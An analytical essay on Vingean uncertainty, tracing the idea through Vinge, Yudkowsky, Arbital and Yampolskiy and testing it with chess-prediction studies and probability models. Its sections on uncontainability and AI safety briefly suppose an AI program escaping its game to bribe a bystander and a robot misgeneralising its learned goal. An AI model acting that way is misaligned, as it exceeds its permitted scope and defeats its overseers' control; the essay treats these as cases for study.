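# Vingean uncertainty: predicting that a stronger agent will succeed without predicting what it will do

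## Knowing the result without knowing the moves

Vingean uncertainty is the state of being confident about the result a more able agent will bring about but unsure which actions it will take. In the usual example, a beginner playing chess against a world champion can be almost certain of losing and still have only a poor guess at the champion's next move. The term comes from writing on artificial intelligence and is named after Vernor Vinge, the American mathematician and science-fiction writer. The state is also common in everyday life, such as when someone hires a good plumber.

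Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher whose essays set out most of the idea, posed the puzzle in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). He imagines Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, playing a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is a weak player, so he can only guess either player's next move by looking for the best move he can find. His guess for a given position is therefore the same whoever is playing, yet he believes that Kasparov is the better player. If that belief doesn't change his guesses about moves, one may suspect that it has no content, and that calling Kasparov brilliant at chess is a polite way of admitting that one has no idea what he will do.

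To believe that Kasparov is better than Mr. G is to make a prediction about how the game will end. Every possible final position is a win for Kasparov, a draw, or a win for Mr. G, if a resignation counts as a move that leads to a lost position. The better one thinks Kasparov is, the more probability one puts on the positions where he wins. Someone who says 60% for a Kasparov win, 30% for a draw and 10% for a loss rates him above Mr. G, and someone who says 85%, 12% and 3% rates him further above. Each class contains an enormous number of positions, and the forecast doesn't indicate where any particular piece will stand. The forecast can still fail, because a vast number of final positions would count against it, and a long match full of draws and losses would discredit it.

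In Yudkowsky's second case, which has no opponent, a visitor to an unfamiliar city gets a lift to the airport from a friend who lives there. The visitor cannot predict whether the car will turn left, turn right or go straight on at each junction, let alone the whole sequence of turns. But even before getting into the car, the visitor is confident enough of the destination to rely on the ride to catch a flight.

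The visitor's confidence rests on believing that the friend wants the visitor to catch the flight, plans well enough to drive across a city, and knows the way. The visitor can believe that the friend knows the way without knowing any of the streets. The prediction depends on all three beliefs. It would be unreliable if the friend secretly hoped the visitor would stay another week, or if he had just moved to the city.

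The visitor can make the forecast without knowing the route or the starting point. If the friend had lived on the other side of town, every turn might have been different, but the forecast would have been the same.

The *predictor* is whoever makes the forecast, usually someone less able in the domain than the agent. An *outcome forecast* is the probability the predictor assigns to the agent bringing about a class of end states, such as "Kasparov wins" or "the car reaches the airport". An *action forecast* is a probability distribution over the agent's next action or a sequence of actions. The agent's *goal* is the class of end states it is trying to reach, and its *capability* is how reliably it reaches that goal across a stated range of situations and opponents. The range matters because a predictor can infer little from Kasparov's results against grandmasters about how he would do against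 a modern chess program, and nothing about how well he drives.

In these terms, Vingean uncertainty is confidence in the outcome forecast combined with doubt about the action forecast, where the doubt arises because the agent is more able than the predictor. Of Yudkowsky's two examples, chess fits this definition slightly better. Much of the visitor's doubt about the turns comes from a lack of information, and ten minutes with a street map would probably remove a good part of it. The weak chess player already sees the whole board, as Kasparov does, but lacks the ability to work out what follows from the position.

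### Calibration and discrimination

A predictor can be unsure of a move without being wrong about it. He is *calibrated* when the things to which he gives probability p happen a fraction p of the time. Over many games, for example, the champion plays the moves that the predictor marked "10%" about one time in ten. Even a weak player can easily be calibrated about Kasparov's moves by giving every legal move the same probability. If Kasparov has 37 legal moves, the predictor gives each of them 1/37, or about 2.7%. Kasparov will play exactly one of the 37, so the predictor's calibration is perfect. The same method works in any other position and against any other player. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, the reference article that gave the idea its name, makes the same point with 20 moves at 5% each.

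Calibration alone is easy to achieve. A useful forecast also needs *discrimination*, meaning that its probabilities separate what happens from what does not. Suppose two people each answer ten yes-or-no questions. One claims 90% confidence in every answer and gets nine right, while the other claims 80% and gets eight right. Both are calibrated, but the first person's answers are more useful.

The uniform forecast over 37 moves has no discrimination, and even a poor player can improve on it. He can raise the probability of common opening moves, nearly rule out any move that would let his opponent be mated on the next turn, and lower the probability of moves that seem to give away the queen. He can be less sure about the queen moves, since a champion occasionally sacrifices a queen for a reason the weaker player has missed. Suppose this lets him discard 27 of the 37 moves but gives him no way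 to choose among the other ten. He then gives each of the ten a probability of 10%. If he did equally well on every turn, his chance of correctly predicting the champion's next twenty moves would be 1 in 10²⁰.

The same player may put 99% on losing the game, and he may be calibrated about that too. His forecasts of the moves and of the result differ in discrimination. Vingean uncertainty therefore counts as a state of knowledge, since the predictor knows a good deal, mostly about how the game will end.

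### Vinge, Campbell and the name

Vinge first met the problem while plotting a story. In 1962, in his last year of high school, he wanted to write about the first man to have a direct link between his mind and a computer. As he recalls in *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge*, he described the plot to his younger sister, who thought it sounded dull except for the chimpanzee that the scientists would test the device on first. He wrote the chimpanzee's story instead, as "Bookworm, Run!", and put off the "important" one, with the human hero, until he was famous. John W. Campbell, the editor of *Analog* magazine, bought "Bookworm, Run!"

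Vinge never wrote the important story. He once tried something similar, but the editor, Campbell, rejected it. "Sorry—you can't write this story," Campbell told him, adding that nobody else could either. Vinge came to think that every writer who imagines an intelligence greater than human faces this problem. He concluded that writers should keep supermen offstage, or show them as children or in disguise.

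"Bookworm, Run!" contains both halves of the later idea, though Vinge does not remark on it. Near the end, a general argues against trying the device on a human being because "we can't outthink that which, by definition, is smarter than we". He still predicts the outcome, though he could not have described the steps leading to it. If the scientists chose the wrong person, he says, nobody could beat that person except by a lucky accident, and the human race would end up dead or domesticated.

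The more pessimistic half of the idea, that we can't predict what a stronger agent will do, became the famous one. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He called this event the Singularity, "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought science-fiction writers had perhaps felt it first, as "an opaque wall across the future", because even their most diligent extrapolations now reached the unknowable, and reached it in the near future. Vinge used the wall to describe a problem for novelists, but readers can easily take it as a limit on what anybody could know.

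The economist Robin Hanson was among those who pressed Vinge on this point. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998), Hanson gathered comments from thirteen people, and Vinge replied to them. Vinge observed that this group objected most often to his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable, and he conceded that he had no decisive argument for it. His intuition still favoured the strong version, but he found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. He was ready to defend the milder claim that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. In a mailing-list post, *Singularity* (1998), Hanson said he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". Another participant, Hal Finney (1998), thought that people might be to such minds as ants are to people and still get some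 predictions right, since ants can predict some of what humans do.

In the same replies, Vinge recalled having suggested, possibly through a character, that after the Singularity people might attain any goal that a human could state and whose success could be measured objectively. He granted that another commentator, Michael Nielsen, had found good counterexamples. Like the airport forecast, the suggestion specifies a result but not the steps that lead to it. In a 2005 talk, *Hardware Trends and Software Futures*, Vinge still described what comes after the Singularity as "intrinsically less knowable/predictable" than earlier technological advances.

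In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog, Yudkowsky distinguished two claims under the heading "Event Horizon". The core claim is that minds smarter than ours will create a future far weirder than most science fiction. The strong claim is that the future after such minds arrive is "absolutely unpredictable", because one would have to be at least as smart as a superhuman intelligence to know what it would do, just as one would have to play at the level of Deep Blue, IBM's chess program, to know where it would move. Yudkowsky named Vinge as the advocate of this school, which is a little unfair to Vinge's position in 1998.

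The strong claim goes wrong at its last step. Even if nobody below Deep Blue's level can foresee its exact moves, since anyone who could would be able to copy them and play as well, someone may still be able to foresee who will win. Kasparov's game with Mr. G and the drive to the airport, which Yudkowsky published the following year, are both cases where the result is predictable although the actions are not. LessWrong's *Event Horizon Thesis*, a short encyclopedia entry from 2012, applied this reasoning to superintelligence, meaning a mind far beyond the human level. If we can predict what its goals will be, we can predict that it will probably achieve them, even without knowing the method. This conclusion depends heavily on our being able to predict the goals.

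The Arbital article introduced the phrase "Vingean uncertainty", probably in about 2015, the date of Yudkowsky's companion piece on the same site, *Cognitive uncontainability*. The article opens with Vinge's account of the Campbell letter, then rejects the view that we "can know nothing about beings smarter than ourselves". The term therefore covers Vinge's uncertainty about actions but not his suggestion that the uncertainty covers everything. The article's example is Deep Blue. Its programmers gave up any hope of intuiting its exact moves when they made it play better than they did. They still knew that it would try to win, because they understood the criterion by which it chose its moves.

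In Arbital's definition, as we consider more intelligent programs, we become less confident of their exact actions and more confident of the final outcome. This claim is stronger than the examples require. The visitor in the car can be sure of the airport and unsure of the turns even if the two don't increase together. This combination of confidence and uncertainty also depends on the domain. In Yudkowsky's companion article, a novice facing a powerful chess program cannot imagine everything it might do on the board, but knows that it will not reach out and upset the board.

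Examples can show that people are sometimes nearly sure who will win a chess game without knowing which moves will be played, but they don't explain how this is possible when the moves alone determine the result. Another question is when such confidence is justified. The rules of chess define Kasparov's goal, and decades of published results show his ability, but few agents are so well documented. Someone who predicts only the outcome doesn't have to calculate the moves, but still needs evidence that the agent is good, and getting that evidence may be the hard part when the agent has no record.

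## Why a weaker predictor cannot foresee the exact moves

A weak chess player who could predict what Kasparov would do in any position could play as well as Kasparov by making those moves in his own games. Weak players do not play that well, so presumably they cannot predict Kasparov's moves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* makes the general claim that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones.

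The imitation argument for the principle runs as follows.

1. A predictor who can foresee the stronger player's move in every position can play those moves himself.
2. Anyone who plays the stronger player's moves plays as well as the stronger player.
3. The predictor does not play as well as the stronger player.
4. So the predictor cannot foresee the stronger player's move in every position.

The argument is valid, so rejecting its conclusion means rejecting a premise. That is hard to do in chess. Anyone can move a bishop where Kasparov would have moved it, and the copied moves will be just as good, except perhaps against opponents who would have played worse because facing Kasparov made them nervous. In other domains, a person may foresee an action but be unable to perform it, as when a spectator knows exactly where a tennis champion will serve but couldn't hit the serve. The argument therefore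 applies only when the stronger agent's advantage lies in choosing what to do, as in chess or finding the way to an airport, rather than in carrying out the choice.

### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, extended the argument from chess to superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person. His one-paragraph proof works by contradiction. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. That person could make the same decisions, and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But by definition nobody is, so the supposition is false.

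Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict which actions such a system will take, even if they know its final goals. Both adverbs matter, because the proof only rules out a predictor who is right about everything, or at least about everything that affects how well the system does. Someone could still be right 99 times in 100 and wrong about a decision that matters. Yampolskiy accepts this, and says that statistical predictions can still be better than random. He also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that the predictor's surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence. That may be roughly true, but it doesn't follow from the proof, which works the same way for a tiny gap as for a huge one.

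In chess, a weak predictor can guess a stronger player's moves much better than chance. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) trained small neural networks on games that Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest chess programs, played against itself. In those games, Leela used a network with 100 million parameters and searched 600 nodes of the tree of possible continuations before each move. One of the small networks had only 4 million parameters and chose its moves without looking ahead, yet it matched Leela's move 58.5% of the time. Random guessing among thirty legal moves would be right about 3% of the time. Nobody could have scored 100%, because Leela's choices were partly random and some positions have several best moves.

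Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, used much harder positions. They looked for ones where AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind chess program that learned by playing itself, chose a move that seemed to rest on ideas missing from human games. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to find the right move, which was taken to be AlphaZero's, and succeeded in 13 out of 52 cases. The grandmasters then studied the continuations AlphaZero had planned, and in new positions involving the same ideas they found 24 out of 51. Because there were only four players, the researchers call this a proof of concept, and they say some of the improvement may have come from the players learning to look for strange moves.

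In one of these positions, a grandmaster moved his bishop straight to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero preferred to put the bishop on g5 first, so that Black would attack it with a pawn, and only then retreat it to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the black king, so White can now give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out ahead. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice loses. A predictor can thus be nearly right about a move and miss its purpose, which is one reason it can often guess correctly without playing well.

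### Running the program by hand

A reader's comment below the Arbital article objects that Deep Blue is a program, so a person could in principle work through its calculations on paper and learn exactly where it will move. Alan Turing did this with his own chess program before any machine existed that could run it. According to ChessBase's *Reconstructing Turing's "Paper Machine"*, he needed more than half an hour for each move.

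Deep Blue examined more than a hundred million positions a second, so a person doing the same exercise at one position a minute would need over thirty thousand years to reproduce three minutes of its search. But the objection is about what is possible in principle. The commenter suspected that Deep Blue is only faster than people, and that Vinge's Principle doesn't apply to it unless there is a time limit.

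The commenter is right about the time limit, though the imitation argument survives. Someone with the program, a pencil and thirty thousand years for each move could predict Deep Blue perfectly, and could also play as well as Deep Blue. The premise that the predictor is the weaker player is false of him. It is also false of someone who keeps a second copy of Deep Blue in the next room. Arbital's article allows for the second copy, since it says that the programmers of a superhuman chess program give up their ability to predict its moves "without machine aid", but it sets no limit on time. A more careful version of the principle would be that a predictor who plays worse than the agent, given a certain amount of time and computing power, cannot foresee all the agent's moves within those same limits. (How much computing a forecast needs is a separate question, which comes up later.)

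The same objection applies to Yampolskiy's proof. He infers that a person who can make the same decisions as the machine is as smart as the machine. This is plausible if the person takes a comparable time to make them. But if each decision takes the person a million years, most people would hesitate to call him as smart as the machine, and without that step there is no contradiction.

### Easy moves and human mistakes

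Vinge's Principle allows for some moves being easy to foresee. When a player in check has only one legal reply, anyone who knows the rules can predict it. A beginner can also be almost sure that Kasparov won't allow mate on the next move if he can prevent it. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), which studies what an observer can infer from an AI system's past behaviour, uses two terms that also apply to chess. It calls a system weakly predictable in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. By these definitions, Kasparov is weakly predictable to a beginner on almost every move, but strongly predictable only occasionally.

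A stronger player cannot always foresee a weaker player's moves either. Kasparov would often fail to guess a beginner's next move, because beginners make many mistakes and there are many possible mistakes to make. A chess program that always found the best move would beat Kasparov but would still mispredict him whenever he made a mistake. Predicting mistakes requires knowing how people think as well as how to play chess.

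Maia-3, a program that Monroe and colleagues also describe, predicts human players' moves from the position, the moves just before it and both players' ratings. It correctly predicted 57.1% of moves in a test of about 884,000 positions from fast online games. The test left out openings, which are easy to memorise, and moves made when time was running out, which are erratic. At low and intermediate levels, accuracy seems to level off at around 50%. Monroe and colleagues explain this by separating two kinds of uncertainty. Weak players' moves are simple but inconsistent, so a better model gains little. Strong players are more consistent, but the reasons for their moves are harder to grasp. Making the model larger improves its predictions of strong play several times more than those of weak play.

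Only the uncertainty about strong players is Vingean, because a more capable predictor would have less of it. Beginners play so inconsistently that almost no predictor could foresee their moves. Monroe and colleagues do not settle whether the best achievable prediction accuracy keeps rising with a player's rating or starts to fall among the very best players.

Some knowledge that helps predict people's moves would be useless for playing well. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) draws on earlier work about the moves people tend to overlook and their preference for captures, checks and chess-club rules of thumb. In its tests, Maia shared the preference for captures and checks, but not people's supposed reluctance to move pieces backwards. Knowing the individual player also helps. *Matilda* (2026) cites earlier work in which tuning Maia to a single player raised its accuracy by four to five percentage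 points, but this took at least 5,000 of that player's games. With about a thousand games, tuning didn't work, and the untuned program often predicted the player's moves better.

### Where perfect play is possible

Noughts and crosses is the standard exception to Vinge's Principle. An ordinary adult can learn to play it perfectly, so no opponent can be better at it, and the assumption that the predictor is weaker fails. The predictor may still be uncertain about moves, because all nine opening squares lead to a draw with correct play and a perfect player might start on any of them. But this uncertainty does not come from the opponent's superior ability, and a wrong guess about the opening does no harm. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020), which is otherwise very pessimistic about control, treats a fixed noughts-and-crosses program as the easy case because people can check its source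 code and be satisfied that it is safe.

Yudkowsky notes that a predictor who relies on the exception has to know that the agent cannot act outside the game. The machine playing even a simple game is part of a complicated world. He imagines a program that switches its transistors to send radio signals, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent in the face. Nobody expects a noughts-and-crosses program to do this, but the rules of the game don't establish that it can't.

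### Strategies the predictor would not recognise

Yudkowsky uses a broader term, *cognitively uncontainable*, for an agent when we cannot hold all its possible strategies in some domain in our minds or make sharp predictions about what it can and can't do there. This is usually because the agent is smarter than we are, but a program that is less competent than a person overall might also surprise us by searching a part of the space of possible strategies that people handle badly. Yudkowsky thinks most anecdotes about AI programs doing surprising things can be seen this way. If so, surprise is poor evidence of superior ability, and an observer who cannot predict a system should also look at how often it achieves its goals.

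He then defines an agent as *strongly* uncontainable when it knows facts that we don't and can use them to devise strategies that we wouldn't recognise as successful even if we saw them in advance. The companion entry *Strong uncontainability* illustrates this with someone from the tenth century who wonders how the twentieth century might cool a house. They might sensibly suggest building it somewhere colder or diverting a stream through the living room, but they would not suggest an air conditioner. Even if they happened to imagine the exact blueprint of one, they wouldn't expect it to cool anything until somebody explained how pressure affects temperature and how electricity can drive a compressor.

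The weak chess player may not see why a champion's move is good, but he knows all the rules and could check the move with enough time. More time would not help the man from the tenth century unless he used some of it to do physics experiments.

Whether to expect the strong form in a domain depends on how well we already understand that domain. The entry gives two reasons to expect it: some domains, above all human psychology, are rich and only partly known, and people in earlier centuries would have been wrong to think they had found the true laws of the universe. But some domains seem well understood. Chemists have good reason to believe that no agent, however smart, could turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. The absence of any sign of alien civilisations is weak evidence that even the most capable agents could not travel faster than light, because that absence would be harder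 to explain if they could. The strong form cannot hold everywhere, since there is nothing left to discover in a formal game of noughts and crosses.

### Does safety require predicting actions?

*Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that predicting an AI system's actions gets harder as the system gets more intelligent and at some point becomes impossible. It concludes that alignment, meaning getting such a system to try to do what people want, also gets harder, because it requires predicting features of the system "like its actions or goals". But if knowing the goals is enough, the impossibility of predicting the actions may not matter much.

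In an essay for a contest on the risks of AI, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call prediction the most fundamental problem in AI safety, and perhaps an insoluble one. They assume that no intelligent system can know with certainty what it will decide before it has finished deliberating. Suppose people had a reasonably simple procedure for determining whether the system would ever do something harmful. The system could run the procedure on itself and learn the result of its deliberation in advance, which contradicts the assumption. They conclude that no such procedure exists.

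The paper acknowledges that this assumption rests on intuition, and its argument rules out only predictions made with certainty. People often predict their own decisions with high probability. One of the paper's examples is being fairly confident, without much reflection, of not having ice cream for dinner. The paper accepts that the argument therefore doesn't rule out probabilistic forecasts of safety, but questions whether these would be good enough. In its view, the stakes are so high that a forecast would need a provable margin of error, which nobody knows how to supply. It also cites a theorem from cybernetics that a good controller must contain a model of the system it controls, so a controller for a superintelligence might be as dangerous as the superintelligence, though I don't think this last argument proves enough.

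The theorem is about steering a system from moment to moment, so it does not apply to someone who only has to decide whether to switch a system on.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the usual reply in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that people can forecast the results of AI systems acting in the real world without forecasting the actions, just as they can with chess programs. Other forecasts of outcomes may also be possible. Yampolskiy quotes Nick Bostrom, who guesses that a superintelligence would spread through space in an expanding sphere at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and suggests that economic reasoning would predict some of what competing superintelligences do.

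Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum know this reply, and they agree that safety doesn't require foreseeing every output. They want to predict whether the results will fall within some acceptable set, such as the outcomes in which humanity survives. Their "prediction problem" is therefore about forecasting outcomes, and Vinge's Principle alone gives no reason to think it insoluble. They object that the reply assumes, without justification, that we know the system's goals. If "goal" is just a summary of what the system tends to do, we must already have predicted its behaviour to know its goal. If the system learned its goal in training, it may have learned the wrong one. They imagine a robot that learns to find the red square in a maze and, once let out into a world with red paint, starts painting the floor. They grant that writing a goal directly into the system would solve the problem, but they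 see no prospect of building advanced AI that way.

The complaint is serious, and it shifts the difficulty from the agent's moves to its goals. Even knowing the goal may not be enough, because an agent can usually reach it in many ways. Yampolskiy points out that most paths to a desirable state are undesirable, often because of their side effects. The visitor on the way to the airport can be sure of catching the flight without knowing whether the friend will run a red light. To predict a safe journey as well, the visitor has to believe that the friend also cares about the other people on the road.

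## How the same guesses about moves can go with opposite forecasts of the result

Yudkowsky devised a thought experiment, also in 2008, in which a sensible predictor makes exactly the same guesses about two chess players' moves but gives them different chances of winning. This may seem surprising, because the moves of a game determine who wins it.

Suppose Yudkowsky writes down, for each chess position he is shown, how likely Kasparov would be to make each legal move. A computer then plays chess by picking moves at random with those probabilities, so it makes a bishop move he rated at 10% one time in ten. He calls this machine RYK, for "Randomized Yudkowsky-Kasparov". The Arbital article describes a version with Deep Blue in Kasparov's place, named RandomBlue.

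Yudkowsky forecasts RYK's next move exactly as he would forecast Kasparov's, yet he expects to beat RYK easily and lose badly to Kasparov. RYK plays worse than Yudkowsky, even though all its knowledge of chess comes from him. He always plays the best move he can see, while RYK plays that move only as often as he expected Kasparov to choose it. RYK also draws each move separately, so it may start one plausible plan and switch to another on the next turn.

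Suppose that on a typical turn Yudkowsky assigns a total probability of 5% to moves that look like blunders. He can't go much lower, because a champion sometimes has a reason to give up a queen. Over a forty-move game, RYK will then make about two of these apparent blunders on average, and it will avoid them entirely in only 13% of games. If Yudkowsky is calibrated, Kasparov also makes about two apparent blunders per game, but he makes them when they work rather than at random, as RYK does.

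Yudkowsky says that he would rub his hands if RYK made a move he had thought very unlikely, and groan if Kasparov did. He is unsure what move either opponent will make, but he is confident that he would beat RYK and lose to Kasparov. He calls the unpredictability of intelligence "creative" and that of a random number generator "noisy". Only his uncertainty about Kasparov is Vingean, because even a far better player couldn't predict RYK's moves more accurately than by using the probabilities RYK draws them from.

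### A lock with ten switches

A simpler example is a door with a lock that has ten switches, each either up or down. The door opens only if all ten match a code. The predictor thinks all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 codes are equally likely. An insider who knows the code and wants to open the door gets one attempt, and so does a coin-flipper, who sets each switch by tossing a coin.

The predictor gives both the insider and the coin-flipper a probability of 1/2 of setting any particular switch to up, and a probability of 1/1,024 of choosing any particular complete setting. But he is certain that the insider will open the door, and he gives the coin-flipper only a 1/1,024 chance of opening it.

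These beliefs are consistent, because whether the door opens depends on the code as well as the switches. The predictor doesn't know which way the insider will set the fourth switch, but he knows it will match the code. The coin-flipper's settings are unrelated to the code. The agents differ in how their actions are correlated with a fact the predictor doesn't know, and a forecast of the actions alone leaves this correlation out.

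Mutual information measures the strength of such a correlation. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) describes it as the reduction in uncertainty about one variable that comes from knowing another. If A is the setting of the switches and C is the code, it is

I(A; C) = H(A) + H(C) − H(A, C),

where H is the entropy, or amount of uncertainty, in bits. One fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. The settings and the code each have ten bits of entropy, whichever agent is at the door. For the insider, the settings and the code together also have only ten bits, since the code determines the settings, so the mutual information is 10 + 10 − 10 = 10 bits. For the coin-flipper the pair has twenty bits, which leaves a mutual information of zero.

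Other agents might know the code imperfectly. If an agent sets each switch correctly with probability q, and its errors are independent, it opens the door with probability q¹⁰.

| Chance of setting each switch correctly | Mutual information with the code | Chance of opening the door |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (coin-flipper) | 0 bits | 0.001 |
| 90% | 5.3 bits | 0.35 |
| 99% | 9.2 bits | 0.90 |
| 100% (insider) | 10 bits | 1 |

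The predictor's forecast of the switches is the same in every row, but his forecast for the door depends on how accurate he thinks the agent is. Even a small error rate matters a good deal, because an agent that is right about each switch 99% of the time still fails at about one door in ten.

The amount of information an agent has doesn't by itself determine its chance of success. Someone who knows half the code and guesses the other five switches has five bits, nearly as many as the agent in the 90% row, but opens the door only one time in 32. Someone who knows the code and deliberately sets every switch the wrong way has all ten bits and never opens it. The predictor therefore has to believe that the agent knows something about the code and will use that knowledge to open the door.

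Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a general limit on how much such information can help. A controller that observes a system can remove more uncertainty about the system's final state than one acting blindly, but this advantage is never greater than the mutual information between the observing controller and the system. In their simplest example, which is in effect a lock with one switch, a system is equally likely to be in state 0 or state 1, and the controller can either leave it alone or flip it. A blind controller can't reduce the uncertainty, while a controller that has seen the state can always make the final state 0, so one bit of information removes one bit of uncertainty. If 0 means that a switch is in its correct position, ten of these systems make up the lock, and all four agents in the table do exactly as well as the theorem allows.

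Touchette and Lloyd point out that the controller needs information here only because leaving the state alone and flipping it both keep the two states distinct. An action that forced the system into state 0 from either state would work without that information, just as a burglar with a crowbar can open the door whatever the code is. An observer who sees only that the door has opened therefore can't conclude that somebody knew the code. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* uses the theorem to study when we can infer that something has a model of its surroundings from the fact that it reliably brings about a result. If the switches are the only way in and each attempt has a new random code, the inference is safe, because anyone without information about the code will succeed about once in 1,024 attempts.

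In chess, the predictor doesn't know which moves are good. Kasparov's moves correlate strongly with the good ones, but RYK's correlate with them only as strongly as the predictor's own judgement does, which isn't very strongly.

### Why chess is stranger than the lock

In chess, the predictor can see the whole board and knows the rules, and a complete list of the moves determines the result. If he had probabilities for the moves in every position that could arise, they would therefore imply a probability for the result.

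To calculate Kasparov's chance of winning, Yudkowsky would multiply the probabilities of all the moves in a game, each given the moves before it, to get the probability of that game. He would then add up the probabilities of all the games that Kasparov wins. He gives every move the same probability whether Kasparov or RYK is playing, so if the other player plays the same way against both, each complete game has the same probability and the totals are equal. A *coherent* predictor, meaning one whose probabilities obey the laws of probability, would therefore have to give Kasparov and RYK the same chance of winning. Yudkowsky gives them very different chances, so his beliefs are incoherent.

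A coin toss decides whether the opponent behind a curtain is Kasparov or RYK. The predictor thinks he would lose to Kasparov 99% of the time and to RYK 5% of the time. He plays a game and loses. Every move he saw was equally likely to come from either opponent, so the moves gave him no evidence about which one he faced, and he should still put 50% on Kasparov. But he thought a loss was about twenty times more likely against Kasparov, so he should put about 95% on Kasparov. The moves determine the result, so these answers can't both be right. This conflict doesn't arise at the door with the ten switches, because the predictor can't learn who set the switches by looking at them, but he learns a great deal about it when the door opens.

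He can't easily repair the inconsistency. If he keeps his probabilities for the moves and works out what they imply, he gets RYK's results, because RYK picks its moves from those same probabilities. He would then have to conclude that he can easily beat Kasparov. If he keeps his forecast of the result instead, he has to give more probability to Kasparov's strong moves, which requires knowing which moves are strong. He should keep both forecasts and rely on Kasparov's record when betting on the result.

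Yudkowsky excuses holding both by saying that he isn't logically omniscient, so he doesn't know everything that follows from his beliefs. With thirty legal moves on each of eighty turns, he would have to add up about 10¹¹⁸ possible games. In principle, a bookmaker could profit from his inconsistency by selling him, for 99 cents, a bet that pays a dollar if Kasparov wins. The bookmaker could cover that bet by betting on individual moves at the predictor's own odds. If those odds imply a 95% chance of beating Kasparov, the cover would cost about five cents. But the bookmaker would have to work through all those games to know which bets to place.

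The lock becomes more like chess if its code is a run of ten binary digits of pi, starting at the millionth. The predictor knows the definition of pi and could calculate the digits, but he hasn't done so. He gives each switch 1/2, both for an agent who has a computer and for one who tosses a coin. Strictly speaking this is already incoherent, since the digits follow from what he knows and the laws of probability would make him certain of them. (What probability to give the result of a calculation that nobody has done is a question for the later discussion of what forecasts cost to compute.)

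A logically omniscient predictor would know the digits, so she would be certain how the agent with the computer would set every switch. She would still give 1/2 to each setting of the coin-flipper's switches, so her forecasts of the two agents' actions would differ as much as her forecasts for the door. A machine that drew its moves from her forecasts of Kasparov would win as often as she expects Kasparov to win. RYK is weak because its moves come from someone who understands much less about chess than Kasparov does.

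### Does a surprising move make a win more likely?

Yudkowsky also makes the stronger claim that the more a better player's move surprises him, the more confident he becomes that the player will win. The Arbital article gives a reason. If Deep Blue makes a move the predictor thought poor, it must have rated that move above all the others, so the predictor should mostly expect the move to be better than the one he had thought best. A small calculation shows that this depends on how sure he was of his own ratings.

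Suppose there are only two moves, and a move's value is the probability that the player goes on to win after making it. The predictor rates the natural move at 0.6 and the odd move at 0.4. The true values are normally distributed around these ratings, with independent errors. A strong player knows the true values and picks the move with the higher one. A randomiser picks each move as often as the predictor expects the strong player to, but without regard to its value. The same strong player then plays the rest of the game in both cases, so only this one choice differs.

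If the predictor's errors have standard deviations s₁ for the natural move and s₂ for the odd one, the difference between the true values has a standard deviation of θ = √(s₁² + s₂²). The strong player picks the odd move with probability Φ(−0.2/θ), and the expected value of the odd move, given that the strong player picked it, is

0.4 + (s₂²/θ) × φ(0.2/θ) / Φ(−0.2/θ),

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area to the left of a point under it. When both errors are 0.15, θ is about 0.21. The odd move then has a 17% chance of being chosen, and an expected value of 0.56 if it is.

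| | Both errors 0.15 | Natural move 0.05, odd move 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the odd move | 17% | 26% |
| Expected value before the strong player moves | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| After the strong player picks the natural move | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| After the strong player picks the odd move | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Expected value before the randomiser moves | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| After the randomiser picks the odd move | 0.40 | 0.40 |

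With equal errors, seeing the odd move chosen raises the predictor's expected value for it from 0.40 to 0.56. That is still below the 0.60 he gave the natural move, so Arbital's conclusion fails here. Yudkowsky's fails too, because the predictor had expected the strong player to reach 0.62 and should now be *less* confident that the player will win. The choice is evidence both that the odd move is better than he thought and that the natural one is worse. In this model, the odd move comes out worse than the natural move whenever the errors are equal, however large they are.

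The claim holds when the predictor was much less sure about the odd move. He may know fairly well what a routine recapture is worth but have little idea about a queen sacrifice, which might lose at once or win by force. With errors of 0.05 and 0.30, the odd move is worth 0.77 when a strong player chooses it, well above the 0.65 he expected beforehand. If the natural move's error stays at 0.05, the odd move comes out ahead once its own error exceeds about 0.105, or roughly twice as much. (The normal curve gives a few impossible values above 1, but capping them only reduces 0.77 to 0.76.)

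The randomiser's choice gives the predictor no information about the value of either move, so his estimate for the odd move stays at 0.40. This is the RYK puzzle on a single turn. The predictor thinks the strong player and the randomiser are equally likely to make any given move. But with unequal errors, he gives the strong player's choice a chance of winning that is ten percentage points higher, and a chess game contains dozens of choices.

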